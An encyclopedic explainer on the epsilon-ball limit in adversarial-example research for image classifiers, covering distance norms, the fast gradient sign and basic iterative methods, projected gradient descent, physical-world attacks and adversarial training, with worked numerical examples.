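# The epsilon-ball constraint on adversarial examples and its role in physical-world attacks

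## Adversarial examples and limits on how far an image may change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph so slightly that a person sees the same picture, but an image classifier gives the wrong answer. Researchers usually set a limit in advance, allowing only images whose distance from the unaltered picture, the clean image, is at most a fixed amount, epsilon. The set of allowed images is the epsilon-ball. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses a version in which no pixel value may change by more than epsilon.

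### Images, classifiers and gradients

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test collection, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each digit is a list of 784 numbers.

An image classifier is a function that turns an image's pixel values into a probability for each class. It predicts the class with the highest probability. The loss measures how far the probabilities are from the correct answer. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for one image is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. If a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a picture of a cat, the loss is about 0.11. If the probability is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3.

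Training adjusts a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Both use a gradient. The attacker's gradient has one entry for each pixel value in the image, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The attacker can therefore raise the loss by brightening pixels with positive entries and darkening those with negative ones. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, computes all of these entries in one pass.

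In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a simple model, in which a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, to show why tiny changes can be enough to fool a classifier. If the attacker changes each of n pixels by epsilon, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score shifts by epsilon times n times the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels and an average weight size of 0.1, changing every pixel by one grey level shifts the score by about 78. Random noise of the same strength shifts it far less because its effects mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

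### Goal, knowledge and permitted change

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and may alter, which together determine whether an attack counts as a success. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats a threat model as part of any defence, because without one there is often no experiment that could prove the defence's claims wrong. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to attack success rates. The rates for a backdoor planted during training and for a visible patch that degrades a task cannot be ranked against each other, because they measure different risks.

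An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). The difference matters most when there are many classes. ImageNet, a large photograph collection, has a thousand, and Kurakin and colleagues point out that an untargeted attack may only cause one breed of sled dog to be mistaken for another, which is not a very interesting failure.

An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box, where the attacker has its architecture and weights, to black-box, where the attacker has neither and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Evaluations of defences mostly assume a white-box attacker. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. The gap between the two settings is also smaller than it looks, because an image made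 to fool one model often fools another. A black-box attacker can therefore train a substitute model, make images that fool it, and use them against the target.

Epsilon limits how much an attacker may change an image. Without a limit, an attacker could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog, which would achieve nothing because "dog" would be the correct label. Too much noise can also defeat the purpose. When Kurakin and colleagues raised epsilon to 128, half of the full pixel range, their simplest attack reduced the classifier's accuracy almost to zero, but people could not recognise the pictures either.

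The limit, epsilon, has to keep an image's true class fixed while still letting the attacker change the image. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, recommends making epsilon as large as possible without changing the class of any image. Epsilon then stands in for human judgement, because researchers can't have people label every altered image an attack might produce. They assume instead that every image within epsilon of a cat picture still shows a cat.

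Limits other than a small distance from the original input can also be sensible. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, define an adversarial example as any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles a clean one. They group attackers by what each must preserve. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to evade the copyright filter and keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture or add a border. A malware author can rewrite a program freely as long as it still does its damage. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with a fake face may not need to preserve anything.

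### Three ways to measure a change

An epsilon-ball needs a definition of distance. Most work on images uses one of the three definitions that Carlini and Wagner (2016) set out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. All three are computed from the perturbation, the list of differences between the altered image and the clean one.

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value.
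- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
- The L0 norm is the number of pixels that differ at all, by however much.

Take a greyscale image of three pixels with the values (100, 150, 200), and three ways of altering it:

| Perturbation | Altered image | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, −4) | (103, 150, 196) | 4 | 5 | 2 |
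| (4, 4, 4) | (104, 154, 204) | 4 | 6.9 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 12) | (100, 150, 212) | 12 | 12 | 1 |

The choice of norm determines which of these changes an attacker may use. An L-infinity limit of 4 allows (3, 0, −4) and (4, 4, 4) but rules out (0, 0, 12). An L2 limit of 6 allows only (3, 0, −4). An L0 limit of one pixel allows only (0, 0, 12), and would still allow a change to that pixel if it turned the pixel completely white.

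Under the L-infinity norm, the epsilon-ball is a box. With epsilon at 4, the first pixel may take any value from 96 to 104, the second from 146 to 154 and the third from 196 to 204, each independently. The limit does not depend on how many pixels change. If an attacker moves all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 4, the L-infinity norm of the change is 4, while the L2 norm is 112.

Papers state epsilon on one of two scales. Some use the 0 to 255 range of the stored image. Others divide the pixel values by 255, so an epsilon of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.03.

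### Constraint and penalty

An attacker's problem can take two mathematical forms. Here, x is the clean image, x′ is the altered one, J is the loss, y is the true class and t is a wrong class the attacker wants.

$$\textbf{Constraint:}\quad \max_{x'}\; J(x', y)\quad \text{subject to}\quad \lVert x' - x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

$$\textbf{Penalty:}\quad \min_{x'}\; c\,\lVert x' - x\rVert_2^2 + J(x', t)$$

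With either the constraint or the penalty, pixel values must also stay within their valid range. The constraint allows any change inside the ball without penalty and forbids any change outside it. The penalty method has no such cutoff but penalizes every change, and the constant c sets how steeply the penalty rises with the size of the change.

An epsilon constraint sets the largest allowed change to a pixel in advance, while under a penalty the size of the change depends on how much it raises the loss. For example, if each grey level of brightening adds 2 to the loss, an attacker with an epsilon of 4 brightens the pixel by 4 levels. If a penalty of 0.1 times the square of the change replaces the constraint, the attacker gains 2d − 0.1d² from a change of d levels, which is greatest at d = 10. If each level instead adds 6 to the loss, the constrained attacker still brightens the pixel by 4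 levels, but the penalised attacker brightens it by 30.

Penalties were first used in this field to find the smallest change that causes a misclassification. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the image nearest to the original, in L2 distance, that the network would assign to a chosen wrong class. That problem is hard to solve directly, so they solved the penalty form with different values of the weight c and searched for the value that gave the closest misclassified image.

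Researchers who set a constraint pick epsilon and report how badly the model performs inside the ball, while those who search for the smallest change report the average distance to the nearest error. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) argue that the bounded version is the better test of security. Minimal changes show how sensitive a model is, but a real attacker has no reason to stop at the first image that barely fools it, and will use as much change as is allowed to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

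### Where the epsilon limit came from

Attacks of this kind predate deep learning. Biggio and Roli date the first to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a linear filter while leaving the message readable.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues introduced the bounded, gradient-based attack in 2013 in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*. Their attacker starts from a malicious sample and follows the gradient towards a "legitimate" verdict, but must stay within a maximum distance, d_max, of the starting point. If a step goes too far, the algorithm projects the sample back onto the edge of the permitted region. They did not settle for the smallest change that works, because a defender can move the threshold slightly and catch a sample that only just crosses the decision boundary.

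Biggio and colleagues measured distance with L1, the sum of the absolute changes, rather than L-infinity or L2. In a demonstration on MNIST, the attacker could change an image by up to 5,000 grey levels in total to make a "3" pass for a "7". That limit allowed a change of about 6 levels in every pixel, or 19 pixels turned from black to white. In their main experiment, on malicious PDF files, the distance was the number of keywords added to the file, and 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to get past a linear classifier. The distance represented the attacker's effort, not whether a person would notice the change.

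Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples independently. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group was studying what image networks had learned, and expected that changing a network's answer would take visible changes to the object or its background. Instead, the changes were almost invisible. On AlexNet, a leading network of the time, the typical change per pixel value was under two levels out of 255. Their paper introduced the term "adversarial examples". It also mentions a small radius epsilon around an image, within which a good classifier would be expected to give the same label, but it doesn't use epsilon to limit the attacker.

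In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues made the L-infinity limit central. They reasoned that an image with 8 bits per value discards any difference smaller than one level, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes that small. In one demonstration, they fooled GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, with an epsilon equal to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. On MNIST, however, they set epsilon at 0.25, a quarter of the whole range, which no sensor would discard. They justified this larger limit by pointing out that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, so people can still read the digits. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by epsilon in a single step, in whichever direction raises the loss.

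An iterative attack under an L-infinity limit also came before Kurakin's paper. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2015 attack by Sabour and colleagues that makes a network's internal response to one image resemble its response to another. The attack uses an iterative optimiser and keeps the largest pixel change below a fixed bound.

Kurakin and colleagues repeated the fast method in small steps and, after each one, clipped every pixel value back into what they called the epsilon-neighbourhood of the clean image. This became known as the basic iterative method. They also asked whether images made this way would still fool a classifier when captured by a camera. Later citations can make their contribution seem broader than it was, but they did not invent the distance limit, the L-infinity norm or the idea of returning to the permitted region after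 a step.

### Supplying pixels and facing a camera

Almost all the attacks described so far assume that the attacker can give the model its input directly. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers often make this assumption without stating it. The assumption is realistic for a spam filter or a malware detector, since the attacker writes the email or the file. It is also realistic for a picture uploaded to a website, provided the site does not resize or compress it first.

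A robot, a surveillance system or a phone app that identifies objects takes its own pictures. The attacker controls a physical object, such as a printed sheet, but the pixel values also depend on the printer, the lighting, the camera's angle and distance, and the image-processing software. The attacker therefore can't count on the model receiving an exact change, such as one pixel 4 levels higher and its neighbour 4 levels lower.

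In a physical-world attack, epsilon limits the difference between the clean and adversarial digital files before printing, but not the difference between the clean file and the photograph that reaches the classifier. Printing and photographing an image can easily shift its pixel values by more than epsilon, even when nobody has tampered with it.

Others had already attacked recognition systems through the physical world, for instance by holding a photograph of someone's face up to a camera. According to Kurakin and colleagues, no one had established whether the very small perturbations that fool neural networks would still work when a camera captured the image. They printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and found that many still fooled the classifier.

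The closest work to that of Kurakin and colleagues was by Sharif and colleagues, who submitted their paper earlier but made it public later. Sharif's group printed patterned spectacle frames to fool face recognition. Their attacker could make large changes to the pixels on the frames but none elsewhere, whereas Kurakin's could change every pixel in the image, but only slightly.

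## How the iterative attack stays inside the epsilon-ball

Kurakin and colleagues made their adversarial images with the fast method, the basic iterative method, and the iterative least-likely-class method, which is a targeted version of the basic iterative method. None of these methods is certain to fool the classifier, and Kurakin and colleagues call every image they produce adversarial, whether or not the classifier gets it wrong.

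### The fast method

The fast method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is a single formula:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

The sign function turns each positive entry of the gradient, ∇ₓJ(x, y), into +1 and each negative entry into −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. Every pixel value with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by exactly epsilon.

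Under the L-infinity limit, the best single step uses only the sign of each gradient entry and ignores its size. For small changes, the loss rises by about g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …, where each g is a gradient entry and each d is the change to that pixel value. Because the limit applies to each pixel separately, the sum is greatest when every pixel moves as far as the limit allows in the direction that raises the loss. With gradient entries of 0.5, −0.02 and 0.1 and an epsilon of 8, the best changes are +8, −8 and +8, and the estimated rise in the loss is 8 × 0.62, or about 5. An L2 limit would apply to the combined change across all pixels, and the best step would be proportional to the gradient.

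The fast method needs only one pass of backpropagation, but it relies on a gradient that is exact only at the clean image. If the loss curves, a full step can overshoot. Suppose that moving one pixel by d levels changes the loss by 0.6d − 0.1d². The gradient at the clean image is 0.6, so with an epsilon of 8 the fast method brightens the pixel by 8 levels, and the loss falls by 1.6. The best change is 3 levels, which raises the loss by 0.9. An attacker who moves one level at a time and recomputes the gradient after each step would stop at 3 levels.

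### Small steps and the clipping function

The basic iterative method does exactly that. It starts from the clean image, x₀ = x, and repeats

$$x_{N+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x_N + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_N, y)\big)\Big\}$$

where α is the step size. The attacker computes the gradient afresh at each new image. The clipping function then acts on each pixel value separately. Writing xᵢ for a clean value and x′ᵢ for the same value after a step, the function is

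$$\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x'\}_i = \min\big\{255,\; x_i+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i-\epsilon,\; x'_i\}\big\}$$

If the step has taken the value below 0 or below xᵢ − ε, the inner maximum raises it to the higher of those two limits. If the step has taken it above 255 or above xᵢ + ε, the outer minimum reduces it to the lower of those two. Otherwise, the value stays the same.

Both epsilon limits use the clean value xᵢ, not the value from the previous step. The ball therefore stays fixed, and a pixel can never move more than epsilon from its clean value, however many steps the attack takes.

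The limits at 0 and 255 keep the result a valid image and are not part of the epsilon-ball. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), a companion paper by the same three researchers, defines the clipping function with the epsilon limits alone.

### Three pixels at epsilon 8

Take three pixels with clean values of 100, 250 and 3, and an epsilon of 8.

| Clean value | Floor | Ceiling | Permitted range |
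|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 − 8 = 92 | 100 + 8 = 108 | 92 to 108 |
| 250 | 250 − 8 = 242 | 255, because 258 is too bright | 242 to 255 |
| 3 | 0, because −5 is too dark | 3 + 8 = 11 | 0 to 11 |

Suppose the gradient is positive for the first two pixels and negative for the third, and that these signs never change. With a step size of 1, the pixels move as follows:

| After step | First pixel | Second pixel | Third pixel |
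|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 250 | 3 |
| 1 | 101 | 251 | 2 |
| 2 | 102 | 252 | 1 |
| 3 | 103 | 253 | 0 |
| 4 | 104 | 254 | 0 |
| 5 | 105 | 255 | 0 |
| 6 | 106 | 255 | 0 |
| 7 | 107 | 255 | 0 |
| 8 | 108 | 255 | 0 |
| 9 | 108 | 255 | 0 |
| 10 | 108 | 255 | 0 |

Clipping first changes a value at step 4, when the third pixel would go to −1 and the function returns it to 0. It also keeps the second pixel at 255 at step 6 and the first at 108 at step 9. The final changes are +8, +5 and −3, so only the first pixel moves by the full 8 allowed. If all three signs were reversed, every pixel would move by 8, reaching 92, 242 and 11 after eight steps.

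If the gradient signs stay fixed, the iterative method gives the same result as the fast method. The fast method would give 108, 258 and −5, which become 108, 255 and 0 when clipped to the valid range. The two methods differ only when a gradient changes sign between steps. If the first pixel's gradient turned negative after step 6, the pixel would rise to 106 and then fall to 102 by step 10, well inside its range. Kurakin and colleagues saw this in images they made at an epsilon of 32, where the iterative methods did not always end on the edge of the ball and left a finer pattern than the fast method did.

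### How many steps

Kurakin and colleagues set the step size to 1, so each pixel value changes by one grey level per step. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. That gives 5 steps when ε is 4, 10 when it is 8, and 20 when it is 16, where the two expressions are equal. Above 16, ε + 4 is smaller, so an ε of 32 gives 36 steps.

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" chose its rule for the number of steps by judgement. The rule allows enough steps for a pixel to reach the edge of the ball, with a few to spare, while keeping the amount of computation manageable. At an epsilon of 8, a pixel can move the wrong way on one of its ten steps and still reach the edge. Each step needs its own gradient, so attacking 50,000 images at an epsilon of 16, which takes 20 steps per image, requires a million gradient computations, compared with 50,000 for the fast method.

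An attacker can also stay within epsilon without clipping. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, point out that T steps of size ε/T add up to at most epsilon. The drawback is that a pixel then reaches the edge of the ball only if its gradient never changes sign.

### Aiming for the least likely class

The fast and basic iterative methods are untargeted, so on ImageNet the wrong class may be very similar to the true one. To get more striking mistakes, Kurakin and colleagues chose as the target, t, whichever of the thousand classes the classifier gave the lowest probability on the clean image. For a good classifier, this class usually looks nothing like the true one. Their example is a dog labeled as an airplane.

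The update has the same form as before, with two changes:

$$x_{N+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x_N - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_N, t)\big)\Big\}$$

The loss now uses the target class t in place of the true class y, and the plus sign becomes a minus. J(x, t) is the negative logarithm of the target's probability, so lowering the loss makes the target more probable. If brightening a pixel would raise J(x, t), the attacker darkens it. The step size, number of steps and clipping stay the same.

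### Results on digital images

Kurakin and colleagues tested all three methods on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with epsilon from 2 to 128. They fed the altered files directly, without printing or photographing them, to Inception v3, a classifier that Google researchers had trained on ImageNet. The team measured top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the classifier ranked the true class first, and top-5 accuracy, the share for which it ranked the true class among the five most probable.

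At the smallest values of epsilon, the fast method halved top-1 accuracy and cut top-5 accuracy by about 40%. Raising epsilon to 32 made little further difference. In the companion paper, Kurakin and colleagues reported that the fast method's top-1 error stayed between 63% and 69% for epsilon from 2 to 32. Beyond 32, accuracy slowly fell almost to zero.

The companion paper also gives exact figures for the iterative methods, on an Inception v3 network with ordinary training:

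| Accuracy under attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative, top-1 | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Basic iterative, top-5 | 94.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% | 30.2% | 28.8% |
| Least-likely-class, top-1 | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Least-likely-class, top-5 | 94.1% | 49.3% | 18.8% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

The least-likely-class method becomes more effective as the epsilon-ball grows, leaving nearly a quarter of the images correctly classified at an epsilon of 2 and fewer than one in a hundred at 16. With the basic iterative method, the share correctly classified soon levels off at about 26%. In the test that raised epsilon to 128, the basic iterative method beat the fast method while epsilon was below 48 but stopped improving as epsilon grew.

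That stall does not seem to be a limit of the method. Dong and colleagues ran the same attack on Inception v3, also with a step size of 1, and it soon reached a 100% success rate as they raised epsilon. They used 1,000 images that the network already classified correctly, so the percentages are not quite comparable, but that cannot explain a stall in which a quarter of all images survived the attack. The more likely cause is a difference in the software or in the trained copy of the network.

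The fast method levels off for a better-understood reason. Its direction comes from the gradient at the clean image, and a larger epsilon only moves the image further in that direction. Dong and colleagues attribute its weakness at large epsilon to the assumption that the loss stays linear over the whole distance. Recomputing the gradient leads to a very different perturbation. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that the perturbations from one-step and multi-step attacks on Inception v3 had an average cosine similarity of only 0.13, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

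Accuracy falls when epsilon exceeds 32 because the noise is so strong that people can't recognise the picture either. The iterative methods make finer changes and leave the picture recognisable.

Kurakin and colleagues kept epsilon at 16 or less for the rest of their experiments. At that size, people see the perturbation as slight noise, if at all, and the attacks still cause many errors. The limit is therefore a judgement about human eyesight and the attacks' effectiveness, not a calculated value.

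The attacks that work best on one network do not transfer best to others. In the companion paper, Kurakin and colleagues took images at an epsilon of 16 that had fooled one copy of Inception v3 and tested them on a second copy trained from a different random starting point. The second copy misclassified 56% of the fast method's images, 46% of the basic iterative method's and 13% of the least-likely-class method's. The researchers suggest that iterative attacks fit one network's exact weights too closely. Photographing a print has a similar effect, and the fast method's images are again the most likely to still cause a misclassification.

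### Projected gradient descent and the random start

Most later work calls this kind of attack projected gradient descent (PGD), after a general optimisation method for problems that restrict the answer to a permitted region. The method takes a gradient step and, if the step ends outside the region, projects the result back by moving it to the nearest permitted point. The attack is called "descent" although it increases the loss, because increasing the loss is the same as descending its negative.

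For an L-infinity ball, the attacker projects an image back into the ball by clipping each pixel value to its permitted range. If the range is 92 to 108, a value of 109 becomes 108. Because each pixel value has its own range, clipping them all gives the nearest permitted image. Other balls need a different projection. For an L2 ball, the attacker shrinks the whole perturbation until it fits. If epsilon is 5 and the perturbation is (6, 8), which has a length of 10, the projection halves it to (3, 4).

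Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the usual name. They described the repeated fast method as "essentially projected gradient descent" and added a random start. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, found the name confusing, since the basic iterative method projects in the same way and differs only in its starting point. Usage has stayed loose, and Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, credit the PGD attack to both groups and call it PGD with either starting point.

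The basic iterative method always begins at the clean image, so on a given network it follows the same path every time. Mądry's attack begins at a random point in the ball. In the worked example, the first pixel might start anywhere from 92 to 108. A pixel may therefore have further to move, since going from 92 to 108 takes 16 steps of one level, more than the 10 that Kurakin's rule allows at an epsilon of 8. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used the same epsilon but took up to 20 steps of two levels.

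A random start helps when the gradient at the clean image is misleading. Tramèr and colleagues found that some networks trained to resist one-step attacks have a loss that curves sharply close to each clean image, so the gradient there is a poor guide to the rest of the ball. A small random move gets the attacker away from this region. Even a one-step attack that began with such a move clearly outperformed the fast method at the same epsilon, on both ordinary and specially trained networks.

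Random starts also let an attacker retry from different points. Mądry and colleagues attacked an MNIST network they had trained to resist such attacks, using an epsilon of 0.3 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The network was 93.2% accurate against a single run of 40 steps. Accuracy fell to 90.4% with 20 runs from different starting points, because an image counts as a failure if any run fools the network. Increasing a single run from 40 steps to 100 lowered accuracy less, to 91.8%. These figures compare one random start with many, so they do not show how much a single random start gains over starting from the clean image.

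Mądry and colleagues also ran the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart in the ball but at very similar losses. The team took this as evidence that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they accepted that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

Croce and Hein later showed that PGD can also fail badly because its step size is fixed, or because the gradient rounds to zero when a network gives the true class a probability very close to 1. In the second case, the sign function returns zero too, so the pixels don't change. On one CIFAR-10 network, dividing the raw output scores by a constant made PGD effective again without changing any of the network's predicted classes.

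PGD is still in use. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) ran it for 20 steps from each of three random starts and kept the worst result for each image. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public benchmark for adversarial robustness. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and two other kinds of attack, one of which needs no gradients.

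## Why the epsilon-ball makes attacks, training and proofs tractable

An L-infinity ball is a box, with a separate range for each pixel value, so the basic iterative method can return to the permitted region by clipping each value to its range. This shape also guarantees that a worst permitted image exists and lets researchers calculate the best attack on a linear model exactly. It gives defenders a definite set of images to train against and, for some networks, lets them prove robustness across the whole set.

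### A worst case that exists

A function does not always have a maximum. Suppose a pixel could take any value below 108, but not 108 itself, and the loss rose with brightness. Whatever value the attacker chose, a slightly brighter one would give a higher loss. If the pixel had no upper limit, the loss might rise forever.

An epsilon-ball rules out both cases because it is compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its own edge (perturbations can be exactly epsilon in size, not just smaller). A continuous function reaches a maximum on any compact set. The loss of an ordinary neural network is continuous in the pixel values, so for every image, at least one permitted perturbation maximizes the loss.

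For images stored as whole numbers, this is true without any theorem, because the ball contains finitely many images. But at an epsilon of 8, each pixel value has up to 17 options, so a CIFAR-10 picture, with 3,072 values, has up to about 10^3,780 permitted versions. Attackers cannot try them all, so they treat pixel values as continuous and follow gradients.

The ball is also convex, so a straight line between two permitted images never leaves it. Every image outside the ball therefore has exactly one nearest permitted image for the projection to find. A rule such as "any image a person would still call a cat" offers no comparable way to correct a step that goes too far. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) gives similar reasons for the popularity of norm-based limits: they are easy to evaluate, compact and efficient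 to project onto. The paper proposes a different limit, based on how far a change moves an image towards examples of other classes, but its permitted set is also convex, so existing attacks still work with it.

### The best attack on a linear loss

The fast method's step is the best permitted perturbation when the loss is linear, as it roughly is close to the clean image. If gᵢ is the gradient entry for pixel value i and δᵢ is the change to that value, each pixel value adds at most ε|gᵢ| to the loss, and all of them can reach that limit at once:

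$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i \;=\; \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| \;=\; \epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_1$$

The gain is epsilon times the L1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the sizes of its entries.

If the n entries have an average size of m, the gain is εmn. Doubling the height and width of an image quadruples n, so it also quadruples the gain if m stays the same, while the L-infinity size of the perturbation does not change. Extra pixels increase the effect of random noise much less. If every entry has size m and the noise moves each pixel up or down by epsilon at random, the loss typically changes by εm√n. The attack is therefore √n times as strong as the noise, which is 28 times for an MNIST digit and about 518 times for the 299 by 299 colour images that Inception v3 takes.

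The gain grows more slowly if the gradient entries shrink as the image gets larger. For example, if m is proportional to 1/√n, the gain is proportional to √n.

For logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of pixel values into a probability for one of two classes, the formula gives the exact worst case. Let y be +1 or −1 depending on the true class, w the weights and b a constant. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the classifier is right, and an attacker can reduce it by at most ε‖w‖₁. With weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, the L1 norm is 3.5. If an image has a margin of 1.2, an attacker with an epsilon of 0.25 can only reduce it to 0.325, so the classifier still gets the image right. An epsilon of 0.4 lets the attacker reduce the margin to −0.2, which makes the classifier wrong. The margin can reach zero when epsilon is 1.2 divided by 3.5, or about 0.34.

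Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of this kind to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits adversarially perturbed with an epsilon of 0.25.

A defender can put the worst case straight into the training loss, without running any attack:

$$\log\!\big(1 + \exp\big(\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 - y(w\cdot x + b)\big)\big)$$

The epsilon term resembles L1 weight decay, a common training method that adds a penalty for large weights, but it sits inside the loss, so it matters less once the classifier has a comfortable margin. Weight decay keeps penalizing large weights even then, and on a deeper network it greatly overestimates what an attacker can do. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results on MNIST when they trained a deeper network against an epsilon of 0.25. When they used weight decay on its first layer instead, even a coefficient of 0.0025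 was too large, and the network stayed above 5% error on the training data.

### Training against the worst case

Deep networks have no such formula, so the defender has to search for damaging images during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote the whole task as one problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, L is the loss, and the expectation 𝔼 is an average over images and their true classes. In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the permitted perturbation of each image that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimisation, the defender chooses weights that keep the loss low even on the perturbed images. Problems of this form date back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

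A low worst-case loss rules out every attack inside the ball, including attacks nobody has invented yet. If the worst-case cross-entropy on an image is below 0.69, the true class has probability above one half everywhere in the ball, so no permitted perturbation can change the prediction.

For each batch of training images, the defender attacks every image using the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per image, so each weight update needed about eight gradient computations instead of one.

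The choice of attack matters a great deal. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on an equal mix of clean images and fast-method images, and its error rate on fast-method images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of the same size instead, the error rate was still 86.2%. But resistance to the fast method can be misleading. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 in three ways and measured its accuracy at an epsilon of 8:

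| Training images | Clean accuracy | Under the fast method | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Fast method | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on fast-method images classified them more accurately than clean ones. It had fitted the narrow set of patterns that the fast method produces, and it misclassified practically every image attacked with PGD. Training against PGD gave partial protection but lowered clean accuracy by about 8 points.

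Robust classification also needs a larger network. A straight line may separate two groups of points but cut through the boxes around them, and a boundary that avoids every box has to bend more. The smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues tested could learn the task from clean images, but when trained against PGD they predicted the same class for every image.

On MNIST, the researchers could see that part of what adversarial training had taught the network was a few first-layer filters that ignore any pixel below a certain brightness. These filters suit MNIST because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank, and a modest change to a blank pixel then has no effect. But when the researchers built such features into a network by hand and skipped the adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

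### When the gradient at the worst image is the right one

To adjust the weights, the defender computes the gradient of the loss as if the adversarial image were fixed. But the worst perturbation depends on the weights, so it moves when they do. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1966, gives conditions under which the defender can ignore this. Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss and δ* the perturbation that causes it. If the loss varies smoothly with the weights and δ* is the only worst perturbation, then

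$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x+\delta^*,\, y)$$

An example with one weight shows why. Let the loss be θδ − δ²/2, where θ is the weight and the attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0.6, the attacker's best choice is δ = 0.6, which gives a loss of 0.18. If the defender lowers θ to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.12 if the attacker keeps δ at 0.6, and to 0.125 if the attacker moves to the new best choice, δ = 0.5. Reacting therefore raises the loss by only 0.005. If the defender's step were a tenth as large, reacting would raise it by a hundredth as much, so the effect is negligible for very small steps.

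The argument can fail when several perturbations tie for the worst. Mądry and colleagues stated that the gradient at any of them, if nonzero, would give a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is wrong. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, a talk by Cevher, a member of the team, gives a counterexample. Let the loss be θδ, again with δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is then |θ|, which is lowest at θ = 0, where every δ ties with a loss of zero. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and the defender lowers θ, say to −0.1. The attacker then switches to δ = −1, and the worst-case loss rises to 0.1. Any step away from θ = 0 raises the worst-case loss, though smaller steps raise it by less.

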